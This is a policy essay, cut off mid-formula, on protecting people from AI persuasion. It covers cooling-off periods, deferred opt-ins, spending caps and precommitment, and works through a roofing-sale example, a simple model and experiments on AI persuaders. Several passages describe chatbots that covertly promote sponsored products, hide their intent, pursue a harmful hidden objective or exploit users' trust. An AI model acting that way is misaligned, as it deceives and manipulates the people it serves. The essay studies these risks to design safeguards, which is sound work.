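# Protecting people from persuasion they do not recognise: delays, cancellation rights, limits and prior commitments

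## Protections that work whether or not the target sees the tactic

Governments, schools and companies protect people from unwanted persuasion in two broad ways. Recognition-based protections help people notice a persuasion attempt or its tactic. For example, regulators require labels on advertisements, teachers show pupils how misleading claims work, and banks warn customers about the lines that fraudsters use. Structural protections are rules on when, how or by whom a decision is made, and they work whether or not the target recognises the tactic. In many countries, for example, a buyer who signs a contract with a doorstep seller has several days to withdraw from it, whatever the seller did.

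For decades, consumer law has used both protections that depend on people recognising a tactic and structural rules that work even if they don't. The choice between them matters more now that large language models, the programs behind conversational AI, give advice, sell products and argue for political causes. If such a system persuades better than any person, and does so by means its targets cannot see, protections that depend on recognition may fail. Structural rules might then have to provide much of the protection.

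Suppose a homeowner with no plans to replace her roof talks for forty minutes with a roofing company's agent, which may be a person or a chatbot. By the end she believes the roof will not last the winter, and she signs an $18,000 contract. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains high-pressure selling with nearly the same example, in which someone at the door talks a householder into buying a new roof they may not need.

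### Persuasion, manipulation and persuasion knowledge

Whether anyone wronged the homeowner depends partly on how the agent convinced her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as offering someone reasons they can evaluate. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone by targeting a weakness in their decision-making. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, apply a similar distinction to the output of AI systems. They call output rationally persuasive if it supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make the person's decision worse.

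El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because most real conversations mix the two. The roofing agent might quote accurate figures on storm damage, mention that two neighbours have already signed, and leave out that a repair would cost a tenth as much. A ban on manipulation would require someone to sort these moves into fair and unfair ones. A waiting period applies to the whole sale, so nobody has to sort them. But it also delays the buyer who heard only good advice and needs a roof before winter, which is a real drawback of structural rules.

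Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. The pressure accounts raise a difficulty for protections that rely on people recognising a tactic, since nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are usually obvious to the target. The homeowner may know that the agent is playing on her fears for her children and still sign.

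The standard account of how recognition helps comes from consumer research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuasion and use that knowledge to cope with it. In the model, the target draws on what she knows about the topic (roofs), the persuader (this company) and persuasion itself. Persuasion knowledge covers what sellers want, which tactics they use, how those tactics affect the mind and how one can respond. People build it up over years from their own dealings and from what others tell them.

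Recognising a tactic changes what the seller's behaviour means to the buyer. A homeowner takes a compliment on her garden as pleasant conversation until she sees it as a way of softening her up. She then learns something about the seller from it, and can discount it, argue back, end the conversation or carry on. In the model, a buyer who recognises a tactic and thinks it fair may trust the seller more, so persuasion knowledge is not the same as suspicion. Susser and colleagues similarly argue that an influence, once noticed, becomes an ordinary part of a person's deliberation.

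### Why recognition may fail

None of this protects the homeowner unless she has the relevant knowledge, remembers it during the conversation and acts on it. A capable AI persuader could stop her at each of these steps.

Her knowledge comes from tactics that she or others have already met. She has probably heard "this price ends tonight" before, but she may not know that an agent can infer from her phrasing which worry moves her most and rebuild its case around that worry in every reply. El-Sayed and colleagues give this real-time adjustment as one reason conversational AI carries a new kind of risk. They add that long interactions allow influence in steps too small to notice. Prebunking (warning people about manipulation or teaching them its techniques before they meet it) can cover only the techniques the teacher knows.

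A persuasive message may also contain no trick to find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) attributes the advantage of AI persuaders largely to how much information they use. The AI systems in the study averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Someone who checks such an AI reply for flattery or false urgency could find none and feel reassured.

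People can miss even a familiar tactic when they are busy. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), as summarised in the textbook chapter *Persuasion and attitude change*, found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how readily the motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A homeowner trying to follow an explanation of roof underlay and flashing has little capacity left to consider the persuader's motives.

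Direct evidence suggests that people often fail to notice persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which the experimenters had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted those titles, 22% of participants reported any bias. When the experimenters also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 15% did. Another group received a warning in advance and saw "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books, but did not choose sponsored titles significantly less often than people who saw no labels.

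There is also some evidence that people can resist manipulation without recognising it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) gave 150 people two tasks with a chatbot whose script included flattery, favouritism towards brands and other manipulative patterns. Participants could flag any message that looked manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted ones. One form of warning, a dismissible alert that appeared at the suspect message, cut the rate at which people followed the steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, with no measurable rise in flagging or reported awareness. The result needs repeating because each group had only 30 people, and some participants may have noticed a manipulative message without flagging it.

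*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for the recognition-based approach. It tested an interface that labels manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Among 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, those who saw the disclosures shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that objective. This shows that people can use the information when they have it, but the interface identified the tactics for them. Its designers started from a catalogue of 17 known tactics, so it might miss methods outside the catalogue.

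These difficulties grow with the skill of the persuader. A superhuman persuader is a system that changes attitudes or behaviour more than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who included four world champions, and the AI systems beat them all. The conditions matter because the contests took place in text, and an AI limited to human speed and message length only matched debaters who had trained against it. A superhuman persuader could still fail to persuade most of its targets.

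### What each rule would do to the roof contract

Of the structural rules, a right to cancel leaves the most to the homeowner, because her contract binds her from the evening she signs it unless she acts. The right gives a buyer a set time after a binding agreement, often called a cooling-off period, to withdraw without giving a reason. In the United States, the FTC's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days for certain sales made at home or at a seller's temporary premises. The text of the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the seller to supply a cancellation form in duplicate. The FTC (2019) tells buyers to sign and date one copy and mail it. European buyers have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, according to Internet and Technology Law's *Key Consumer Protection Update in Europe*. Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell to them through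 a website or app have also had to display a withdrawal button, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*.

A button makes cancelling easier, but the homeowner must still change her mind in time. She doesn't need to understand what the agent did to her, but she must have enough doubt to act and know that she can. An experiment by Salvi and colleagues hints that such doubt may be rare. They let participants swap their chosen book for a dollar, then revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and offered the swap again. In the groups that had faced active persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points, from between 30% and 39%. But a person who owes $18,000 has far more reason to reconsider than one who has a free e-book.

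A deferred opt-in reverses the default. The sale goes through only if the buyer agrees to it after a set time has passed. The homeowner ends her evening with a written quotation but no contract, and she owes nothing unless she later agrees to the sale. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies a rule of this kind to guaranteed asset protection (GAP), an add-on insurance that car dealers sell with a vehicle. The FCA's *ICOBS 6A.1 Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) contracts* requires the dealer first to give the customer the price, the main exclusions and, among other things, the fact that other firms sell the product. The dealer must then wait at least two clear days before concluding the sale. The FCA wanted to prevent dealers from introducing and selling the policy on the same day, and to limit their advantage at the point of sale.

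Under an exception to the FCA's rule, the dealer may conclude the contract the day after giving the information if the customer initiates it, consents to the earlier date and confirms that they understand the restriction. A seller who can talk someone into the policy can perhaps talk them into those steps too. Even the full wait protects only a buyer whose conviction weakens. If the homeowner is as frightened for her roof on the third day as on the first, she will still say yes.

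A mandatory delay closes the loophole because neither party can waive the wait before an act takes effect. Suppose the homeowner signs, but no work may start and no money may move for seven days. Unless the law also lets her withdraw or requires a second yes, the delay only postpones the contract to the eighth day. If she can withdraw, she still has to use the week, by asking another roofer or talking to a friend. She is better off than a buyer with an ordinary right to cancel because the company does not yet have her money.

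A commitment rule is a limit or policy that a person adopts in advance and cannot lift immediately. The homeowner might have told her bank in January to block any payment above $2,000 and to require a week's notice for any change. When the agent asks for a larger deposit in October, the payment fails even if she suspects nothing. She has to make the effort before the conversation, by foreseeing in January that she might be susceptible to persuasion, though not which tactic will be used. The week's notice is essential because otherwise the agent could persuade her to lift the limit during the conversation.

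A hard cap is a maximum that the law or an operator sets on stakes, losses, time or quantity. If the law limited home-improvement contracts concluded in one visit or chat to $5,000, the roof sale could not go through that evening, however convinced the homeowner was. She would not have to recognise the tactic, change her mind or do anything. But the cap restricts buyers with good reasons just as much, and sellers may split one job into four contracts. It can also cause displacement, in which the restricted behaviour moves to another product, seller or channel.

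The contract might need the signature of a second person, such as a relative or an independent adviser who has not spoken to the agent, so that the homeowner does not decide alone. The homeowner only has to pass on the papers, and the second person can judge the price without knowing anything about sales technique. The protection depends on the second person's independence, but the homeowner will probably repeat the agent's arguments, sincerely and perhaps well, and a chatbot can talk to both people.

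A ban on uninvited contact acts earliest, by preventing the conversation. The homeowner doesn't have to do anything unless the ban works through a register of people who refuse sales calls, which she would have to join. The ban doesn't help when she starts the chat herself, as people usually do with AI assistants.

### An act, a belief or a relationship

All seven rules apply to an event, such as a signature, a payment or a call, so they suit persuasion aimed at a single act, like getting the roof contract signed tonight. If the agent's influence over the homeowner lasts only as long as the conversation, even a short wait may be enough protection.

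A persuader may instead aim at a lasting belief. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as any change a system makes to its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. Here the value of a delay depends on persistence, the share of the immediate persuasive effect that remains at a later date. If the homeowner's belief about her roof persists in full, she will sign the same contract after a two-day deferred opt-in, unless she uses the time to check. A hard cap would still block the purchase but would not change her belief. Many beliefs, such as those about a vaccine or a political party, lead to no transaction that a rule could postpone.

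The third target is a relationship of trust, which a persuader can build first and use later. Burtell and Woodside describe users of the companion chatbot Replika who soon shared intimate details with it, and they warn that someone could use such trust for a specific persuasive goal. Suppose the roofing advice came from an assistant that the homeowner had consulted every day for a year. A ban on uninvited contact would not apply, because she starts the conversations herself. She would keep talking to the assistant during a waiting period, and might well ask it whether to cancel. A spending limit that she could lift only after a notice period would still hold until that period ended. A requirement for a second signature would also hold, provided that the other signer did not take advice from the same assistant.

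## Why delays, defaults and prior commitments should work, in theory

How much a wait protects the homeowner depends on how reluctant she was before the conversation, how much the agent reduced that reluctance and how quickly the effect fades. A small model combines these three factors.

### A buyer, a pitch and a wait

Let v be the value that a buyer would put on the deal, net of the price, if nobody had pressed her. The buyers who need protection are those for whom v is below zero. Persuasion adds an amount s, of which a share f(T), its persistence, remains after a time T. The buyer signs if

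v + s > 0

and still wants the deal at time T only if

v + s·f(T) > 0.

Suppose the new roof is worth $3,000 less to the homeowner than it costs, but the agent's pitch makes her value it $5,000 more. She expects a gain of $2,000 and signs. If 40% of the pitch's effect remains two weeks later, it adds only $2,000, so she expects a loss of $1,000 and no longer wants the contract. Her neighbour heard the same pitch, but a new roof is worth only $1,000 less to him than it costs. After two weeks he still expects a gain of $1,000 and still wants the contract.

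A seller who visits many households will meet both kinds of buyer. If the size of v is spread evenly between 0 and s among those who sign, a share 1 − f(T) of the persuaded buyers will have changed their minds by time T. These are the buyers whose v is more than s·f(T) below zero.

Now take f = 0.4, so that 60 of every 100 persuaded buyers no longer want the deal. Under a right to cancel, each of them has to do something about it. If the chance that a regretful buyer acts is 10%, the right undoes six sales in 100. Under a deferred opt-in, the 60 do nothing and their sales lapse. If 90% of the 40 still-willing buyers complete the purchase, 36 sales go through and the rule stops 64. It also loses 10% of the purchases that people wanted all along, because those buyers have to come back and say yes too. All these figures are illustrative. With the same 10% and 90%, other values of f give:

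| Persistence f(T) | Buyers who no longer want the deal | Sales a right to cancel undoes | Sales a deferred opt-in stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 2% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The gap between the last two columns comes entirely from inertia. If every buyer acted on what she wanted at time T, both rules would stop 60 sales in 100 at f = 0.4. But regretful buyers who do nothing stay in the contract under a right to cancel and out of it under a deferred opt-in. In the bottom row nobody has changed their mind, so the 10% are people who never got round to confirming.

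Counting sales understates the benefit, because the buyers who drop out are the ones with the most reason not to buy. With f = 0.4, those who drop out started an average of 0.7s below zero, while those who stay started 0.2s below. If v is the right measure of loss, the 60% who change their minds therefore account for 84% of the total loss.

The assumption of an even spread matters a good deal. If most persuaded buyers were already nearly willing to buy, with their numbers falling steadily from a peak at v = 0 to none at v = −s, only 36% would change their minds at f = 0.4. If their numbers instead rose steadily from none at v = 0 to a peak at v = −s, 84% would. A more powerful persuader might produce either pattern, by picking people who are almost convinced or by winning over people who were far from it.

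### Hot and cold states

Emotion is one reason to expect f to fall. In *Explaining social behavior*, the social theorist Jon Elster observes that emotions tend to have a short half-life, so almost any obstacle to acting at once could help. Beliefs may last much longer. Suppose that 60% of the agent's effect on the homeowner is alarm, which halves every day, and 40% is a belief about her roof that does not fade. Then f(T) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 2^(−T), with T in days. After three days f is 0.475, and after 14 it is almost exactly 0.4. On these invented numbers, most of the fall in f happens in the first three days, and the next eleven raise the share of regretful buyers only from 52.5% to 60%. A longer period would need another justification, such as giving her time to get a second quotation.

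People in an excited or frightened ("hot") state also tend to expect the feeling to last, and people in a calm ("cold") state make the opposite mistake. Economists call this projection bias. Michel and Stenzel (2019), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, use a formula from George Loewenstein and colleagues, in which a person in a hot state predicts her cold-state value as

α × (hot value) + (1 − α) × (cold value).

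When α is 0 she predicts correctly, and when α is 1 she cannot imagine feeling any different.

Suppose the homeowner would value the roof at $20,000 when anxious about it and $12,000 when calm, and that she will be in each state half the time. Its true average value to her is $16,000. With α = 0.5, she thinks while anxious that she would value it at $16,000 even when calm, so she estimates the average at $18,000. She is therefore just willing to pay the contract price of $18,000, and on average she will lose $2,000.

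Michel and Stenzel put such buyers in a market with a single seller who knows about the bias and sets the price. If the seller's costs are low, it sets a price that cold buyers will also accept. If costs are higher, it charges more and sells only to hot buyers, who on average lose from the purchase. A compulsory wait followed by a confirmation makes the high price less profitable, because only buyers who are hot on both occasions confirm. If half of all buyers are hot at any time, only a quarter now complete the purchase at the high price. The seller may then cut the price to sell to everyone, in which case the rule also helps people who never change their minds.

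Michel and Stenzel compare this with a right to return the product. The buyer then decides with the product in front of her, so she never keeps something she regrets. But a seller who targets only the hot buyers can raise the price to the most they will pay, which leaves them with no gain. Neither policy is therefore better in every case. The comparison also assumes that returning a product is free and easy, which is optimistic for most goods and unrealistic for work such as a finished roof, which cannot be returned.

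Persistence plays a similar part in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), which models AI-driven selling. A platform offers products to a user who learns their quality slowly. Some products are "glossy", meaning that they look better than they are, and AI tools let the platform learn which ones. The user gains from the platform's use of AI when the gloss wears off quickly and loses when it lasts. Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation* explains that a platform cannot exploit a false appeal for long if users soon see through it. Yet *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) says that existing evaluations of AI manipulation pay comparatively little attention to whether changes in behaviour persist.

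### The economic case for cooling-off periods

Fading emotion is only part of the usual justification. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (Hoeppner, 2014) summarises earlier arguments in law and economics that cooling-off periods curb market power, help buyers with products whose quality they cannot see, and widen their choice. All three arguments apply to the roof. During the visit, the homeowner deals with only one seller. She cannot judge the quality of the work and may never be able to, which makes a roof what economists call a credence good. A few days would let her find another roofer to compare with the first and ask about the quality of the work.

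Cancellation rights also have drawbacks, according to the same literature. A buyer who can cancel may take less care before signing, which economists call moral hazard, and the seller bears the risk that she will cancel. If she pays only after the cancellation period ends, the seller also loses the use of the money in the meantime, a cost that Rekaiti and Van den Bergh discussed in their comparison of European cooling-off laws (2000). For an $18,000 roof, a two-week delay at 5% annual interest costs the seller about $35, so cancelled jobs are likely to matter more. Faure and Luth add in *Behavioural Economics in Unfair Contract Terms* (2011) that sellers pass on the costs of consumer protection where they can, and that higher prices may make some products unaffordable for poorer households.

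Hoeppner himself doubts that the usual right to cancel works, because it gives sellers a reason to produce compliance that outlasts the cooling-off period. They can do this by drawing on people's wish to return favours and to act consistently. The psychologist Robert Cialdini found that some sales organisations responded to cooling-off laws by having customers fill in the agreement themselves, because people stand by what they have written. In the model, the rule itself has raised f. If f goes from 0.4 to 0.8, the right to cancel undoes two sales in 100 instead of six.

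Hoeppner proposes a deferred opt-in, which presumes that the buyer has withdrawn unless she confirms. He compares it to the German law on contracts with minors, which generally depend on the consent of a legal representative. In a doorstep sale, the buyer takes the representative's role herself when she later decides whether to confirm. A buyer who regrets the purchase no longer has to act, but the new default does nothing about a seller who has raised f. At f = 0.8, the opt-in would stop 28 sales in 100, down from 64.

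### Contact during the wait

A persuader can keep f high more simply by talking to the buyer again. For the homeowner whose alarm halves every day, f is 0.4 after two weeks without further contact. If the agent calls on day 13 and restores her alarm in full, f is 0.7 when she decides on day 14. The deferred opt-in then stops 37 sales in 100 and the right to cancel undoes three. If the agent is on the line while she decides, f is back at 1, the right to cancel undoes nothing and the opt-in stops only the 10% who fail to complete it. An agent that finds a better argument on the second call could push the effect above its original level.

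Michel and Stenzel's result weakens for the same reason. They assume that a buyer's state at the second decision is independent of her state at the first, so being hot twice is fairly rare. A salesperson would have to work to keep hundreds of buyers hot for two weeks, but a chatbot could write to each of them every morning at almost no cost.

Some buyers will keep the conversation going themselves, especially with an AI system they already trust. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes "relationship-based deceptive patterns" in AI companions. These are interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships to get them to act in ways that benefit the product.

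A delay therefore also needs a rule about contact. The law could forbid the seller to raise the deal during the wait, or restart the wait after each sales contact, so that every call postpones the sale. The second option needs little policing where the seller's own records show the calls, but it would also penalise a roofer who rings back to answer a sensible question. Neither option covers a general-purpose assistant that the homeowner asks for a second opinion, unless its operator has to follow the same rule.

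### Binding oneself in advance

A person can also act before the pitch instead of waiting after it. *The intimate contest for self-command*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), opens with the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. She advises him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song, to have himself tied up. Schelling, who returned to the subject in his 1982 Tanner Lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, proposed thinking of a person, for some purposes, as a series of selves who disagree. For example, the self who sets the alarm clock has different aims from the self who hears it, and may take steps to defeat that later self.

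*Ulysses Revisited* (Elster, 2009) lists the reasons people have for binding themselves, including passion and foreseeable changes of preference. People bind themselves by removing options, making them harder or more expensive to choose, delaying them, or keeping themselves from knowing that they exist. Most structural protections use one of these devices. A hard cap removes an option, a mandatory delay postpones it, and a ban on uninvited contact keeps people from learning about it.

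The ropes are a commitment rule. They stop Ulysses from acting on the song, but they don't make it less persuasive or help him see through it. He is fully persuaded and still sails past, so f could be 1 for him without causing harm. The homeowner's payment limit works in the same way until her notice period with the bank ends.

The analogy with Ulysses is weak in one respect. He was warned of a specific danger, and smokers and gamblers know from experience which temptation to expect, but the homeowner has no history of buying roofs on impulse and may see no reason in January to restrict herself. Elster remarks that people rarely impose delays on themselves to counteract passion, and suggests that they may lack the technology. A bank that offered limits with a notice period would supply that technology, but would not give people a reason to use it. A rule that set a moderate limit for everyone,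 and let people change it with a week's notice, would depend less on people foreseeing the temptation.

### Why a waiver undoes the protection

Tying Ulysses to the mast works because the crew ignore what he says once he can hear the song. If they untied him on request, the ropes would not protect him. The delay on car dealers' sales of GAP insurance could fail in the same way, because dealers can sell it early if the customer consents.

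A waiver can be added to the model as an amount k of trouble and hesitation, so that the buyer signs both the contract and the waiver if v + s > k. If k is 5% of s, which seems high for ticking a box, the rule protects only the 5% of persuaded buyers who were on the edge of refusing. The other 95% have just heard an argument strong enough to overcome their reluctance to buy the roof, and signing the waiver takes much less persuasion. The seller may not need a separate argument for the waiver, since a homeowner who expects the roof to fail this winter will see waiting as a danger.

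The decision to waive a protection has to be made outside the persuader's influence. The simplest way to do this is to make the waiver subject to the same delay, like the notice period on the homeowner's bank limit. Another is to give the decision to someone who has not heard the pitch. For example, an emergency exception could depend on a building inspector finding a hole in the roof, rather than on the homeowner saying she needs the work urgently.

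A bright-line rule also spares people from having to judge each case when they are least able to judge well. The essay *Precommitments* contrasts two women who object to factory farming, one who considers each dish separately and one who eats no animal products. The first constantly has to rely on poor information, some of it from people with an interest in her answer, and each exception makes the next one easier. The same reasoning supports a rule of never making a large purchase without sleeping on it. An exception for really good offers would defeat the rule, because a capable seller can make almost any offer look really good.

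Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one who begs them to cancel it. In the story the answer is easy, since only the second can hear the Sirens. But in a market, a persuader can also reach a person before she commits, and talk her into a long gym membership or an automatic payment by presenting it as a commitment to her better nature. *Precommitments* warns that people who can bind themselves too strongly may expose themselves to scams. It seems sensible to let people tighten a limit immediately but loosen it slowly, and to treat a promise to spend like any other sale.

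### Beliefs that outlast any delay

Even if a good enough persuader changes people's minds for good, as in the bottom row of the table, a wait gives them time to get new information. Let c be the amount by which other people's views and a second quotation lower the buyer's estimate. She still wants the deal only if v + s·f(T) − c > 0, and the share who change their minds rises to 1 − f(T) + c/s. With f = 0.9 and c equal to 30% of s, it is 40%, against 10% without the new information. Raising c with an official notice that names an independent roofer might be less burdensome than lowering f with another week of waiting. The persuader can counter this too, by telling the homeowner in advance that rival firms will play down the damage. If the belief also survives checking, only hard caps and commitment rules still work.

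### Acts that no rule covers

If the law delays roofing contracts, the agent can instead sell an inspection plan, ask for a loan or have the homeowner buy gift cards. An adaptable AI system is likely to be good at finding such alternatives. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a platform can manipulate more intensively as the number of products grows, because it has more low-quality, glossy ones to offer. In the model, this displacement reduces the benefit proportionally, so if half of the 64 sales that a deferred opt-in stops are replaced by something equally harmful, the net reduction is 32.

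Rules on payments are harder to get round than rules on products, because most schemes to take someone's money have to move it. A bank's limit applies whether the payment is for a roof, an inspection plan or a loan. Persuaders who switch methods to avoid a rule may also make less money, which would weaken their incentive. This argument does not apply when the persuader wants something other than money, because people can give away a password or a vote without going through any step that a rule could delay.

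### The cost to people with good reasons

Sometimes the agent is right. The homeowner may have put a low value on a new roof only because she did not know that the old one was failing. Then v is a poor measure of her interests, and a rule that returns her to it harms her. A delay alone favours whichever claims stay persuasive, and a vivid falsehood may outlast a sound but dull argument. Checking the advice works better, because a second roofer's inspection of the timber will support good advice and undermine bad advice.

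The model can be used to estimate roughly when a deferred opt-in is worth the sales it loses. At f = 0.4, it stops 58 more unwanted sales per 100 persuaded buyers than a right to cancel does, and loses ten sales per 100 buyers who wanted the product all along. If stopping an unwanted sale matters as much as losing a wanted one, the opt-in is better when there are fewer than 5.8 willing buyers for each persuaded one, or fewer than 2.6 at f = 0.8. Opt-ins therefore suit products that sell mostly through persuasion, and would be a poor rule for groceries. The calculation assumes that lost sales are lost for good, although many of these buyers can come back the following week. It also leaves out the harm that delay does to buyers with an urgent need, such as repairing a leaking ceiling.

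### Paternalism

Critics also object to protecting adults from their own decisions. The debate is partly about which kinds of paternalism are worrying. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, explains that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism by whether the choice is voluntary. Stopping an ill-informed or incompetent choice is soft, and overriding the voluntary choice of a competent adult is hard. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead calls a measure soft if it preserves freedom of choice.

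A waiting period passes Sunstein's test, because the buyer can still do anything she likes once it ends. The result on Feinberg's test is mixed, because the delay protects a buyer whose decision was more the agent's doing than her own, but also holds up someone who has been comparing roofs since spring. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) favours "asymmetric" paternalism, meaning rules that help people who make mistakes and place little burden on everyone else. Grossmann denies that waiting periods meet this standard, because they also delay careful buyers. A limit that a person sets for herself is much easier to defend, but a legal cap on what anyone may spend is hard paternalism on either definition.

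Some critics worry more that mild rules may lead to harsher ones. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* traces a line of proposals from automatic enrolment in savings plans, through cooling-off periods, to taxes on fatty food. One reply is that a mild rule could make a harsh one unnecessary. Grossmann tested this with 2,702 Americans, who each made rules for a player. The player could open up to 25 boxes worth $20 apiece, but one box would wipe out all the winnings. All the rule-makers could cap the number of boxes opened, and one group could also make the player wait a day before choosing.

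In that group, 39% imposed the wait. About 65% set a cap, against 68% of those who could not impose a wait, and the average cap was practically the same. So people used the wait in addition to the harder rule, not in place of it. There was no sign of a slippery slope either, since the wait did not make people keener on caps. But the rule-makers paid nothing for using both tools, and a game with boxes stirs up less feeling than a gun purchase or a failing roof, so legislators might behave differently.

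### Persuading the lawmakers

In *Paternalism and Psychology*, the economist Edward Glaeser (2006) argues that people's openness to influence, which is used to justify protecting them, is also a reason not to move decisions from the many to the few. If people are easily misled when they shop, they are at least as easily misled when they vote or hold office, because they then have weaker reasons to get each decision right. It should also be cheaper to sway a few officials than millions of consumers. As evidence, he notes that ten American companies each had a bigger advertising budget in 2004 than all of that year's federal election campaigns combined.

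Glaeser acknowledges that total spending is weak evidence of what it costs to change one more mind. His argument also depends on mass persuasion being expensive, which was reasonable in 2006, when reaching each household personally took a salesperson. If a chatbot can hold a million separate conversations for little more than the price of a thousand, the public loses most of the protection it got from its size. Officials become easier targets too, but Glaeser allows that divided government raises the cost of influencing them, since a measure may need the approval of the legislature, the executive and the courts. This structure protects the lawmakers themselves by requiring several decision-makers and a long wait between proposal and effect.

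He also complains that the public can't easily monitor soft paternalism and that it trains governments in persuasion. These objections apply more to public warnings and awareness campaigns than to delays. Anyone can check whether a statute requires three days or fourteen, and a government doesn't need to be good at persuasion to enforce the wait. An industry can still do a lot of damage through exemptions, because a clause letting customers waive the wait "at their own request" would attract far less notice than repeal.

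## Experiments with AI persuaders: how strong the effect is and how long it lasts

Researchers have measured the immediate effect of AI persuaders in tens of thousands of conversations. The value of a waiting period depends on how long that effect lasts, which researchers have measured at only a handful of follow-up dates.

### AI against human experts

The main evidence comparing AI with skilled human persuaders comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a proposal about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about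 something non-political, and the persuasive effect is the difference from that group.

AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
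| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool then let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims but were only one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. The 4.1-point gap in the last row comes from the second experiment alone. Measured the same way, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.

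Averages might hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader. The highest of the 318 estimates was four points below AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% in the human groups. Knowledge of the issue gave participants only modest protection, since AI's lead was 7.0 points among the less knowledgeable and 5.4 among the more knowledgeable.

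### A speed limit for the persuader

The most likely reason for AI's lead is the amount of information it can deliver. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values worked less well. Giving the model personal information about its target added less than one percentage point, so an agent may gain less than expected from working out which worry moves the homeowner most. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

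To test this explanation for AI's advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies in their second experiment to an average of about 50 words, down from 294, and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, close to what the debaters had managed. The experiment also serves as a trial of a structural rule that puts a hard cap on the length and speed of a persuader's replies.

Under the cap, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), but the AI still moved opinion by nearly ten points, about 70% of its usual effect. The cap might satisfy a regulator who worries that whoever owns the best AI will win every argument, but it would do little for the homeowner, who would still face an AI as persuasive as a champion debater with weeks of preparation.

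At these lengths, an uncapped AI wrote around 1,900 words in a typical conversation and a capped one about 350. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each dropped by nearly 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

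This fits the information account well, but the cap changed length and speed together. A slower reply also gives people more time to think of objections. If that extra time accounts for part of the effect, a rule that only slowed the AI down might achieve that part without shortening its answers. The experiment did not include a slow AI with long messages or a fast AI with short ones, so it can't separate the effects of length and speed.

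Enforcing the word limit proved awkward. When the researchers simply told the models how long their messages should be, some regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day with the formula

ℓ = (E − p·M) / (1 − p),

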